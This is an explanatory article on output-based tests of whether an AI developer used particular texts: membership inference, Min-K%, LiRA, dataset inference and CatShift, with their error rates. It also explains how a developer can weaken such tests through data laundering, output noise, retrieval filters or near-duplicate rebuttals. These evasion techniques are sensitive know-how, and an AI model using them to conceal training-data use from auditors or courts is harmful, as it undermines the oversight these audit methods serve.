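# Proving from its outputs that an AI system used protected data, and whether the proof survives changes to the system

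## What has to be proved, and what the suspect can change

Output-based tests of data use are statistical methods for judging, from a finished AI system's behaviour, whether its developer used particular texts or images to build or run it. They come from privacy research. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) asked whether someone who can only query a model can tell that a given record, such as a patient's hospital file, was in its training data. They used Google's and Amazon's commercial machine-learning services to build classifiers from 10,000 retail transaction records, then guessed which records had been in the training data. Their median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's. Later researchers adapted the method for data owners who want evidence that somebody took their data. Du, Zhou and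 colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 27 papers relevant to this kind of audit and found that almost all dealt with images. Much of the work on language models is newer.

Suppose a publisher has 10,000 articles online and suspects an AI company of using them. The publisher is the rights holder, the company is the suspect, and the court, arbitrator or regulator that weighs the evidence is the judge. The publisher cannot look inside the company's systems, so its evidence is what the product returned in response to its queries. The judge will want to know how often the same evidence would turn up against a company that had never used the articles.

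### Training on an article, or fetching it

The company could have used the articles in two ways, and they leave different evidence.

One is training. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and training adjusts its numerical weights so that it gives a higher probability to the text it is processing. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over all tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 for that token, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Since training lowers the loss on the training text most directly, an article from the training data tends to have a lower loss afterwards than a similar article from outside it. Sometimes the effect is strong enough that the model can reproduce a passage word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

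A text leaves only a faint trace in a model that has processed it once. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models so that they could compare models that had processed a text with models that had not. The models had up to a billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Even with these comparisons, their test could not separate used texts from unused ones well when training made a single pass over the data. Repetition improved the test considerably. Its AUC (the chance that it scores a random used text above a random unused one) rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained a small model twice over half the data instead of once over all of it.

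The company may instead have put the articles into a retrieval system. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The operator first cuts the documents into chunks and indexes them. When a question arrives, the system may rewrite it, then searches the index and gives the model both the question and the passages it found. In the standard version, described in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026), the search uses embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and the system fetches the few chunks nearest to the question. The operator can add an article and delete it the same day without changing the model's weights.

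Evidence that a system retrieves articles is therefore not evidence that its model was trained on them, or the reverse. If the product quotes an article from yesterday's paper, it has almost certainly fetched it, but the quotation doesn't show whether the publisher's articles were used in training. If the company empties its retrieval store, tests of retrieval stop working at once, while any traces of training remain in the weights. In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides at run time whether to search and how often, so a single question that draws no trace of the articles may not have triggered a search.

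### What counts as evidence

Suppose the publisher writes 20 quiz questions. Each shows a genuine sentence from an article alongside three rewordings of it, and the product has to pick the genuine one. The null hypothesis is that the company did not use the articles. If that is true, and nobody could spot the original by its style, the product should get about 5 of the 20 right. If it gets 11 right, the p-value is the probability that a system that is guessing would get 11 or more right, which is 0.4% if the answers are independent.

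The publisher has to choose the score at which it will accuse before it sees the result. If it accuses at 11 or more, its false positive rate is the same 0.4%; at 10 or more it would be 1.4%. If a model trained on the articles picks the original 60% of the time, it reaches 11 in about 76% of quizzes. That percentage is the test's power, and it means the test misses about one guilty company in four.

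All of this depends on the figure of one quarter. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, define the false positive rate as the probability, over all the ways training could have gone without the data, that the test's score would still fall in the range taken to show that the data was used. A researcher with a small model can estimate this rate by retraining the model without the data. A publisher cannot retrain someone else's commercial model, and does not know its training set, so it has to justify its figure in some other way.

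Such a figure may be wrong for ordinary reasons. Other websites may have quoted the articles, for example. Zhang and colleagues describe a model whose developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from the training data but kept the encyclopedia pages and reviews. The model would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability in the text than an equally plausible name that the author might have chosen, and a test based on such probabilities could wrongly indicate that the books were in the training data. In the quiz, if quotations elsewhere let an innocent product pick the genuine sentence 40% of the time, the chance of 11 or more correct answers is nearly 13%, about thirty times the figure the publisher gave the judge.

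Researchers often report the AUC instead of a p-value or power at a stated false positive rate. A test can have a good AUC and still be useless for accusing anybody. For example, a publisher might test 100 articles that the company did not use. Eighty score lower than every article the company did use. The other twenty are weather reports and stock tables, so formulaic that any model predicts them easily, and they score higher than every used article. The AUC, which is the probability that a random used article scores higher than a random unused one, is then 0.8. But to falsely flag at most 1 in 100 unused articles, the publisher must set its threshold above the score of every used article, so the test detects none of them.

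Some real tests beat chance on average but fail at low false positive rates. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues applied a simple test, which treats low loss as a sign of use, to an image classifier. It was right 60% of the time on an even mix of used and unused images. At a false positive rate of 0.1% it found none of the used images, and it did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the test should have been most reliable, only 48% had been in the training data. In *ImpMIA* (2025), two tests on the same kind of image data both reach an AUC of about 0.81, but one of them fails when the false positive rate has to be low. For this reason, it is now common to report power at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%.

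How low the rate has to be depends on how likely the accusation was before the test. A p-value of 0.4% does not mean a 0.4% chance that the company is innocent. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership*, use a formula for the share of accusations that are correct, where p is the proportion of tested items that really were used:

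share correct = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose a test is run on 1,000 articles, 100 of which were used, and it catches half of the used ones with a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 50 used articles and 45 unused ones, so nearly half of its accusations are wrong. If the false positive rate were 0.1%, it would flag 50 used articles and about one unused one. Jebreel and colleagues ask for 95% of accusations to be correct when a tenth of the items were used. This requires the test's power, the share of used items it catches, to be at least 171 times its false positive rate. No test with a false positive rate of 1% can meet that standard, even if it catches every used item. They were considering an attacker searching through personal records, and a publisher with other grounds for suspicion starts from better odds. If use and non-use are equally likely beforehand, 19 times is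 enough. Testing articles one at a time is still risky, because if the company used none of the 10,000, a test with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 100 that could be shown to a judge as evidence. The quiz is in effect a single test on the whole collection, which avoids this problem and combines signals too weak to mean anything for one article.

### What the publisher can query

The tests the publisher can run depend on what the product returns. Researchers use "black-box" inconsistently. Some apply it to services that return token probabilities, while *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) reserves it for services that return only text and calls those that return token probabilities "gray-box".

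| Access | What the rights holder obtains | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The product's answers | Quizzes; sampled continuations; attempts to draw out long passages; searches for watermarks or planted facts in answers; the contents of a retrieval store |
| Token probabilities | Also the probability of each token | Scores based on loss; reading mode, if the service scores text that the user supplies; ranking a planted string against strings never published |
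| Fine-tuning access | The right to train the model further on chosen examples | How the model's behaviour on an article shifts after further training |
| Open weights | The model itself | All of the above for training, plus tests on gradients and internal activations |

Most commercial services are in the top row. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) reports that they typically restrict access to the numbers behind token probabilities, which rules out much of the published work. A user thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message for GPT-5-series models as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", where logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities. White-box access, to weights and gradients, is even rarer, and *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) considers it seldom realistic for commercial services.

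Besides access to the model, the strongest loss-based tests need reference models, which the tester trains with and without the item to learn what scores to expect. Training even one reference model for a large language model is too expensive for most researchers. Hayes and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the model under test adds new data to it, which makes it harder to say what the result shows about the original training.

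### What the company can change

The company may change its system to hide what it did, but many of the changes that weaken a test are routine engineering.

Before training, the suspect can have another model reword every article and train only on the rewordings, which is data laundering. It can remove duplicates, which weakens the trace of the most widely copied articles, because text that occurs many times in a training set is easier to memorise. It can also filter the data. If the filter removes all the publisher's articles, there is nothing to prove, because the null hypothesis is then true. If it removes only hidden strings or marked passages, the suspect still uses the rest of the articles, but the evidence is gone.

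During and after training, the suspect can add noise to the learning process, delete some of the network's weights (pruning), or train the finished model further on other data. When it deploys the model in a product, it can round off, alter or withhold the model's numerical outputs, refuse certain requests, block answers that copy a source, or pass every answer through a paraphraser.

Du and colleagues measured some of this on image classifiers. In one experiment, the rights holder blended a faint pattern into a tenth of the training images, which the classifier learns to associate with a particular answer. When the rights holder also changed the labels on the marked images, the test detected the mark 96.2% of the time. Ten more rounds of training on clean images lowered that to 88.9%, while adding a little random noise to the classifier's outputs instead lowered it only to 95.5%. When the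 labels stayed correct, which makes the marks harder to notice, detection started at 87.0% and fell to 72.5% after the extra training and to 53.5% with the noise. The noise reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. So evasion can require almost no loss of accuracy, and how well a mark survives depends on details of its design. These were small networks that sort pictures into ten classes, and the percentages do not carry over to language models.

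A retrieval system gives the operator more places to intervene, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) review in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 studies. The operator can withhold passages whose embedding distance from the question falls outside a set range, condense or reword passages before the model gets them, steer the model away from verbatim copying as it writes, or screen the finished answer. Some of these measures make the answers worse. In one study the survey cites, the distance rule cut a standard score for answer quality from 0.39 to 0.13. When Liu and colleagues added a guard against copied wording to a small open model, copied runs of 20 tokens disappeared entirely, but an attacker who could ask three questions, each adapted to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. A publisher's test for its sentences can therefore fail on a system where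 a test for its facts would succeed.

Nearly all these changes affect the test's power. In the quiz example, if the company trained on reworded articles and its model therefore picked the genuine sentence 40% of the time instead of 60%, the probability of reaching 11 correct would drop from 76% to 13%. The test would probably fail to detect the use of the articles, so a failed test would be almost worthless as evidence of innocence. But the false positive rate would not change, because it concerns companies that did not use the articles, and 11 correct answers would mean what they meant before.

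A raised false positive rate is the more dangerous fault because it makes positive results unreliable. It can happen without anyone cheating, if the articles are easy to predict, other sites quote them, or the publisher set its threshold on one kind of text and applied it to another. Changes to the model can also cause it, if they shift the scores of innocent systems away from the ones the publisher used to set the threshold. The safest protection is a test whose false positive rate can be calculated in advance. If the rights holder picks a string at random from 1,000 possibilities and publishes it where only a crawler will find it, a model that has no connection with the choice has at most a 1% chance of ranking that string in its top ten, whatever else its developer has done to it.

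### When a test counts as robust

In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) model the dispute as a procedure with a prosecutor, an accused and a judge. The prosecutor, here the publisher, presents a text and a way to query the model, and claims that the text was in the training data. The judge cannot see the training data, which trade secrecy, privacy law or contracts may keep closed even during a lawsuit. The accused may have rewritten its training texts in any way that keeps their meaning. The judge must treat any score above a fixed threshold as showing that the text was in the training data. Ertan and colleagues start from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the 1993 US Supreme Court decision that made reliability a condition for admitting expert evidence, but they present their scheme as a technical model and do not propose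 a legal standard.

Their definition of robustness requires, roughly, that the test's score move by less than a fixed margin when a text is replaced with a rewrite that keeps its meaning. A rewrite counts as keeping the meaning if a similarity measure places it close to the original and a model fine-tuned on it is about as useful as one fine-tuned on the original. With a threshold of 0.60 and a margin of 0.05, a text that scores 0.70 will still score above 0.65 after any permitted rewrite, so the verdict stands. A text that scores 0.62 could fall below the threshold, so the definition doesn't guarantee that its verdict will stand.

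Read strictly, the formula compares two texts on the same model. But the publisher's worry is that the company trained on the rewrite while the publisher queries with the original, which calls for comparing two models on the publisher's text. Any score with a fixed range satisfies the definition if the margin is wide enough, but the margin protects a verdict only if it is smaller than the score's distance from the threshold. The definition covers rewriting but not further training, output filters or other changes. It also does not cover errors, so a test that gives every text the same score counts as perfectly robust even though it detects nothing.

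## Testing for text that was never marked

The publisher put its articles online years ago without hiding any marks in them, and the company it suspects sells access to a finished commercial model. Most rights holders are in this position. The only trace they can look for is a slightly lower loss on text the model was trained on.

### Four ways to score a text

The oldest test treats a loss below some threshold as a sign that the model trained on the text. But loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A competent model that trained on neither gives a legal disclaimer a lower loss than a poem.

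*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes several corrections for this. One of them, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the K% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. Suppose the company trained on a ten-token sentence, and its model now gives eight of the tokens a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.2 and 0.1. The average loss is 0.48. A stock phrase that the company never used gets 0.99 on eight tokens and 0.12 on the other two, for an average loss of 0.43, so raw loss wrongly makes the stock phrase look more likely to be training data. With K set to 20, the score covers only the two least probable tokens in each text. It is 1.96 for the used sentence and 2.12 for the stock phrase, so the used sentence now has the lower loss.

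Another correction is to score the same text on a reference model that was not trained on it and compare the two losses. A difficult text should be hard for both models, so the remaining difference ought to reflect training on that text. Maini and colleagues used small reference models trained only on synthetic or freely licensed text. But any other difference between the two models also affects the comparison. If the company's model was trained on more news than the reference model, it will do better on all news articles, including ones that were not in its training data.

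The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in their 2021 paper on image classifiers, uses many reference models instead of one. The tester trains them to resemble the suspect's model, each on a random half of a large pool of texts. About half of the models will have trained on any given article, so the tester can group the models' losses on that article by whether they trained on it. The tester then calculates how much more likely the suspect model's loss would be in the first group than in the second. Suppose the losses in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, with means of 2.45 for models trained on the article and 2.50 for the others. If the suspect's model has a loss of 2.44 on the article, that loss is about twice as likely if the model trained on the article as if it did not, which is weak evidence that it did.

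| Score | What the suspect's model has to return | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | The probability of every token in a text the tester supplies | A threshold |
| Min-K% | The same | A threshold and a choice of K |
| Reference comparison | The same | One model whose developer did not use the text |
| LiRA | The same | Dozens of models or more, built to the suspect's recipe, about half of them with the text |

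Few commercial services return these numbers, but a court could order a company to provide them. Maini and colleagues assume that a neutral arbiter would obtain the losses and run the test.

### How much the scores detect

Papers on language models have reported AUCs of about 0.8 for such scores, but they mostly compared training texts from before a model's cutoff date with unused texts from after it. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) drew both kinds of text from the same sources to build a benchmark called MIMIR, and most of the tests barely beat guessing. This left open whether the scores were poor or the texts had left too little trace in the model for any score to detect.

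Hayes and colleagues trained their thousands of models to settle this. They gave LiRA 128 reference models for each test and trained each model with one pass over the amount of text usual for its size. The best AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model, with about a billion, scored 0.553. Ten passes over the data raised the AUC of a mid-sized model from 0.573 to 0.797, but developers of large models commonly make only one. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 287 were not. The publisher's own scores are cruder than LiRA, so it should expect worse results on similar models.

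Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of a single document more directly. The Allen Institute for AI releases the training data for its OLMo 2 models and the order in which training processed it. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the one-billion-parameter model, with new documents swapped in. They matched these documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. They used the institute's own model as the reference. Its training data was identical apart from the swaps, so no rights holder will have a better reference.

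With that reference, the AUC for documents inserted once was 0.767. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test caught 3.8% of them. A publisher using this test on 10,000 articles would flag about 380 if the company had used them all and about 100 if it had used none. A more refined score caught 8.8%, and separate thresholds for each type of source raised this to 31.4%. Scores that used no reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5.

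Use is easier to detect when a document is repeated in the training data or when many documents are tested together. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers up to 32 times, and the test began to catch most of them between four and eight copies. When they pooled documents, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect use with 80% power at a false positive rate of 5%. They needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier published version of the same model, which a rights holder might really have.

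The trace also survived ordinary further training. After Banaei and colleagues put both models through the institute's full recipe for turning a raw model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained. When a document appeared in training mattered more, as documents from the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. These results apply to a company that trained on the articles as published. Rewording is a separate problem, which the next section covers. Developers' routine precautions can also weaken the tests. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), standard measures against overfitting substantially reduced LiRA's precision without reducing the model's accuracy.

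### Why a low loss does not prove use

The error rates in these experiments are known because the researchers controlled the training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can establish an error rate this way for a commercial model, however good the score becomes.

Their argument starts from what the judge needs to know. Suppose the company collected the article, then flipped a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The null hypothesis is that it did delete it. If T(f, x) is the score of article x on model f, and S is the range of scores that the publisher counts as proof, then

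FPR = probability that T(f, x) falls in S, over all the models f that training without x could produce

The publisher cannot retrain the company's model to estimate this. Even if the company disclosed its data and methods, the publisher would have to pay to train a large model many times.

The cheap substitute is to keep the one model that exists and score other texts x′ that the company certainly did not use:

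estimated FPR = share of the unused texts x′ for which T(f, x′) falls in S

The first formula varies the model and holds the article fixed, and the second does the reverse. Zhang and colleagues use an invented case to show how much the two can differ. In half of all possible training runs without the disputed article, the model gives that article a loss of 0, and in the other half a loss of 1. Every other unused article always gets a loss of 1. The publisher accuses the company if the loss is below 0.5. The test never makes a mistake on the other unused articles, so the estimated rate of false accusations is zero, but the true rate for the disputed article is 50%.

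Comparing a published text with other texts can still give a valid error rate, but only if the publisher drew the text at random from the comparison set and publishing it changed nothing else in the training data. Random strings that only a crawler will find can meet both conditions, and Zhang and colleagues accept them as proof, along with watermarks and the extraction of long verbatim passages. Ordinary articles do not meet the conditions, and each of the three workarounds that researchers have tried fails to meet at least one of them.

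#### Later texts

The easiest way to find texts that the company did not use is to take ones published after it finished collecting data. But articles from different years differ in topic and vocabulary, so a test may detect the texts' age rather than whether the company used them.

Maini and colleagues found that Min-K% was separating passages by period rather than by whether they had been used in training. They tested it on WikiMIA, a widely used test set that takes Wikipedia passages from before 2023 as the used texts and later passages as the unused ones. Min-K% had an AUC of about 0.7. They then replaced the older passages with others that the developers of the Pythia models had kept out of training. Neither group was now in the training data, so a valid test should have scored 0.5, but Min-K% still scored 0.7. When they compared used and unused Wikipedia passages from the same period,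 its AUC fell to about 0.5.

Debeshee Das and colleagues went further in 2024 and left out the model. Banaei and colleagues recount that simple classifiers given only the texts outperformed published tests on several benchmarks. Researchers call these classifiers "blind baselines". If a classifier can tell the two groups of articles apart without querying the company's product, a good score on those groups is no evidence about the product.

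#### Texts from around the cutoff date

To reduce the drift, Matthieu Meeus and colleagues proposed comparing texts from just before a model's cutoff date with texts from just after it. When they did this with scientific papers from the month on either side of the February 2023 cutoff of OpenLLaMA, an open model, simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart.

Zhang and colleagues accept that this deals with the drift, but it leaves little to test. A publisher whose 10,000 articles appeared evenly over ten years has about 83 from the right month. The company is also least likely to have used these articles, since it may have crawled the publisher's site a year before its official cutoff. Even if it did use them, they had little time to spread to other sites, and models memorise text best when there are many copies of it. The comparison group could itself include articles the model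 was trained on, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data can include some material from after the official cutoff.

#### Unpublished drafts

Maini and colleagues suggest that authors use unpublished text for comparison, such as a newspaper's earlier drafts of its articles or a novelist's rejected chapters. The company cannot have crawled these, and they come from the same author and period as the published text.

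Drafts are usually less polished than the final version, so the published text might score better on any model. The more serious objection from Zhang and colleagues is that publication changes the rest of the web. In the full version of their Harry Potter example, J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" and "Harry Potter" are equally likely. The two names are about equally common in the United Kingdom. The test compares the model's loss on the published book with its loss on the same book with the hero renamed Leo Osborne. This looks like an ideal experiment because chance alone decided which version was published.

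But reviews and encyclopedia pages would still make the model more likely to choose Harry Potter, even if the books were not in its training data. A fair estimate of the error rate would require changing every review, encyclopedia entry and piece of fan writing as if Rowling had published the other name, then training the model again. The same holds for a newspaper article that other sites quoted or summarised.

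The size of such effects can be partly measured. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used an index that counts the exact copies of any sentence in the public training data of OLMo 2 and Pythia. Nik Khah took sentences from the middle of famous novels, changed one word in each to a near-synonym, such as "house" to "cottage", and checked that the new version did not occur in the data. In over 90% of the pairs, the model gave the original a lower loss, by about 0.4 per token, which makes each token about one and a half times as probable. The gap was about as large for originals with one copy in the data as for those with a hundred, so at these counts it reflected the novelist's choice of word rather than training.

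Loss separated used sentences from altered ones, with an AUC of 0.83, when the sentences had around a thousand copies or more. These were famous lines common in the training data of both model families, so Nik Khah could not separate the effect of copy count from that of fame. The test had only twelve such lines, and a sentence of 10 to 16 words carries much less signal than an article. Still, changing only the comparison texts raised the AUC on the same twelve lines from 0.83 to 0.94.

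Banaei and colleagues found a similar effect from related texts. Scientific papers the model had never trained on gained 0.042 in average log-probability per token because other papers from the same source were in the training data. Training on a particular paper added a further 0.023. So if the company had licensed a rival newspaper's archive, that archive could improve its model's predictions of the publisher's articles by more than training on them would add.

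### Pooling many texts

Maini and colleagues agree that tests of single texts are unreliable, so they test a whole collection. Their method, dataset inference, needs the suspected articles and a private set of comparison texts of the same kind, such as drafts. The arbiter splits each set in two. Because no single score works on every kind of writing, the arbiter computes 52 scores for each text in the first halves, including raw loss, Min-K% and comparisons with reference models, and fits a linear model that combines the scores to separate articles from drafts. The arbiter then applies the linear model to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether the articles look more like training data than the drafts do, on average.

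The test was tried on Pythia models and the 20 parts of the Pile, the public collection of texts they were trained on. Comparing 1,000 texts used in training with 1,000 that weren't gave a p-value below the chosen threshold of 0.1 for every part, and often below 10⁻³⁰. Comparing two sets of unused texts always gave a p-value above the threshold. For more than half the parts, about 100 texts were enough. The threshold is loose for an accusation, since even if every assumption holds, it allows a false alarm in one of every ten tests on unused texts.

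Pooling more text gives the test enough power, but if the comparison set is flawed, it also makes a false accusation look more certain. The t-test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if articles and drafts come from the same distribution. That probability is the false positive rate only if nothing except training could make their scores differ. Suppose the final articles are slightly better edited and so score a tenth of a standard deviation higher on any model. With 100 articles and 100 drafts, a company that trained on none of them would typically get a p-value of about 0.24. With 1,000 of each it would be about 0.013, and with 10,000 of each, less than one in a trillion.

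Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested whether models had been trained on the training part of standard question sets, using the test part for comparison. On Pythia models and the Pile, where both parts are random samples of the same material, dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases and made no false accusations. For all three sizes of OLMo 2, it wrongly reported that the developers had used the training questions of MMLU and DROP. A likely reason is that the two parts of those sets differ in difficulty or style. The method also missed real use. For seven medical models, it never detected one of the question sets. Across the three methods and 25 models in the study, 201 of 335 results were correct.

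Publishers who have no drafts can generate substitutes. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a method that trains a language model to write alternative endings for the suspected texts, then uses these as the unused set. Because real and synthetic writing differ, the method fits one classifier on the texts alone and another that also uses loss-based scores, then tests whether the scores improve classification. On three parts of the Pile, this gave p-values of 0.04 or less for used data and 0.74 or more for unused data. When Zarzecki and colleagues trained the generator on only 2,000 texts, about what a benchmark offers, 12 of 32 results were correct, fewer than if they had answered "not used" every time. With a generator trained on nearly the whole of each part, 23 were correct. The method controls for how artificial the endings look, but not for quotations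 of the real articles elsewhere on the web.

### Testing without probabilities

Both of these methods need token probabilities, which companies usually withhold. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CatShift, a method that needs only the model's text answers and permission to fine-tune it, which some companies sell as a service. CatShift relies on the idea that fine-tuning a model on text it has already trained on revives patterns in its weights, and so changes its answers more than fine-tuning on new text does.

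The tester cuts each article in half and fine-tunes the model to continue from the first half to the second, using about 600 articles. The tester then asks the original and fine-tuned models to complete other articles from the same collection, and measures how much the answers changed. The tester does the same with texts the company cannot have used. A statistical test compares the two sets of changes, and a low p-value suggests that the articles were in the original training data.

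On a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, CatShift had an AUC of 0.979 over 22 parts of the Pile and detected 95% of the used parts at a false positive rate of 5%. With only 22 unused parts, one false positive is a rate of 4.5%, so the experiment cannot measure performance at a 1% rate. At the fixed threshold of p < 0.1, which a real tester would have to choose in advance, CatShift had no false positives on this model but missed seven of the 22 used parts. It had one false positive on each of two other models.

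Xiong and colleagues also tested a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, at an estimated cost of $156 per collection. The p-value was 0.00006 for books they believed OpenAI had used and 0.71 for books they believed it had not. OpenAI has not disclosed its training data, so it is uncertain which books it used.

The company can interfere with the method by no longer selling fine-tuning, or by adding random noise to the model's internal scores for the next token. When Xiong and colleagues tested such noise, only a large amount brought the p-value above 0.1, and that amount more than doubled the model's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. A smaller amount, which raised perplexity by about 9%, moved the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.088, so a judge who required 0.05 would have rejected the result.

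The argument of Zhang and colleagues also applies to CatShift. Fine-tuning a model on a newspaper's articles should change its answers about that newspaper's articles more than its answers about other kinds of text, whether or not the company had already trained on them. The experiments on the Pile avoid this problem because the used and unused texts came from the same sources. To do the same, a publisher would again need unpublished texts that match its published ones. The errors suggest that style matters. False alarms were most common for Project Gutenberg's old books, and Xiong and colleagues suspect this is because regular narrative prose resembled text the model had trained on. Misses were most common for scientific papers, which vary widely.

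### What the company can answer

If the publisher brings a positive result to the judge, the company can challenge the test's error rate. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a procedure in which the accuser submits a list of items it says were in the training data, with evidence that its test rarely makes mistakes. The company then looks for items that closely resemble those on the list but that everyone agrees it did not use. It can search public collections, generate lookalikes, or make small changes to items that the test has already cleared. It doesn't need to know anything about the accuser's method, because it can use its own model to find items that the model represents in nearly the same way as the listed ones. If the test flags these too, the judge has reason to dismiss the test.

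In experiments on image classifiers, the false positive rate on such lookalikes was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. Rezaei and Liu compare this with DNA evidence, where experts calculate the chance of a match within the relevant population group because genetic variants are more common in some groups than others. The publisher's test would similarly need a low false positive rate on agency reports about the same events. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) similarly concludes that when a record has near-copies, a positive score cannot show which version the developer used. A company could therefore reply that it trained on a licensed summary or a reader's lawful quotation.

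Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, show that a third party who plants text on the web can also make a test give the wrong answer about a developer who collected data in good faith. They count a passage as used if the training data contains anything sufficiently similar to it. The attacker looks for a text that isn't similar enough to count but raises the passage's score as much as a real copy would. An author with a grudge could plant such texts and sue. The attack can also hide a passage that the developer did use, and replacing a single training text was enough to do this. The attack pushed the accuracy of several tests well below guessing. Their experiments used fine-tuning data, where each text leaves a stronger trace than in pretraining, but they also prove a general trade-off in which the more accurate a test is on clean data, the more room an attacker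 has to mislead it.

The boldest reply a company can make is to show that the model could have been trained without the disputed item. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) calls this a "proof of repudiation". Each training step adjusts the model's weights using a small batch of data. For each batch in its training record that contains the disputed item, the company looks for another batch without the item that would have produced almost the same adjustment. It then presents a log containing the substitutes, and anyone can rerun each step to check that the result matches within a set tolerance. Kong and colleagues produced valid logs for at least 98.8% of the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

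Such a log shows that the company could have built the model without the item, not that it did. The method also requires the company to disclose its training record. The demonstrations used small image classifiers and removed one item at a time, and removing 10,000 articles at once would mean finding many more substitute batches. The method fails for items unlike anything else in the data, because no other batch has the same effect on the weights.

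## When the text is rewritten before training

In every test so far, the publisher queries the model with its articles exactly as published. Data laundering, or training only on reworded articles, can defeat such queries. In one experiment in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on Wikipedia articles that GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style. Raw loss separated used from unused articles perfectly (AUC 1.000) when the model trained on the originals, but the AUC was only 0.539 when it trained on the lyrical versions. At a 5% false positive rate, the test caught 4% of the used articles after training on the lyrical versions, slightly fewer than guessing would.

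Few companies would want a model trained on some kinds of rewritten text, such as an encyclopedia turned into verse. Ertan and colleagues asked how well a rewrite can hide its source while remaining useful as training data.

### Rewriting that keeps the meaning

Their tool, SAGE, uses a language model to split each document into structure (headings, citations, code and identifiers) and prose. SAGE copies the structure unchanged, has the language model rewrite the prose, and gives the result two scores.

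The first score measures how well the rewrite keeps the original passage's meaning. SAGE runs both texts through a separate small language model. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then converts the model's internal activity for each text into a long list of features, few of them active at once. The score is the similarity between the two lists, and identical lists score 1.

The second score measures how much of the wording survived. It averages the overlap in words, three-word sequences and five-character sequences. Suppose the original is "The council voted on Tuesday to close the library" and the rewrite is "On Tuesday councillors decided that the library should shut". The two sentences share 4 of their 13 distinct words and none of their three-word sequences.

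SAGE accepts a rewrite with a meaning score of at least 0.60 and a wording overlap of at most 0.35. Otherwise it prompts the language model to rewrite the text again, staying closer to the meaning or moving further from the wording. After three failed attempts, SAGE keeps the version with the largest gap between the two scores.

A harsher version, SAGE-R, drops the structural parts and runs the prose together. It also replaces names, numbers and dates with numbered placeholders, which the model ignores in training. This removes about a tenth of the text. In one example, SAGE rewrote a commenter's "Typical WSJ rubbish" as "Standard WSJ nonsense", and SAGE-R then replaced "WSJ" with a placeholder.

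### What rewriting does to the scores

Ertan and colleagues took five kinds of text from the MIMIR benchmark, including arXiv papers, Wikipedia articles and Hacker News discussions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, for three passes over the originals, and fine-tuned other copies on the rewrites. They ran eight tests based on token probabilities, always querying with the originals. A baseline with no access to the model scored between 0.50 and 0.53, so the used and unused texts did not themselves differ noticeably.

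They fine-tuned in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, a widely used method that needs less compute, freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of added ones. The table gives the range of results across the five kinds of text. The power figures are for the strongest of the eight tests, the comparison with a reference model.

| Trained on | LoRA: average AUC | LoRA: power at 1% FPR | Full: average AUC | Full: power at 1% FPR |
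|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.66–0.69 | 12–20% | 0.96–0.97 | 100% |
| Originals without names, numbers and dates | Not reported | Not reported | 0.91–0.95 | 97–100% |
| SAGE rewrites | 0.56–0.60 | 3–8% | 0.79–0.86 | 75–97% |
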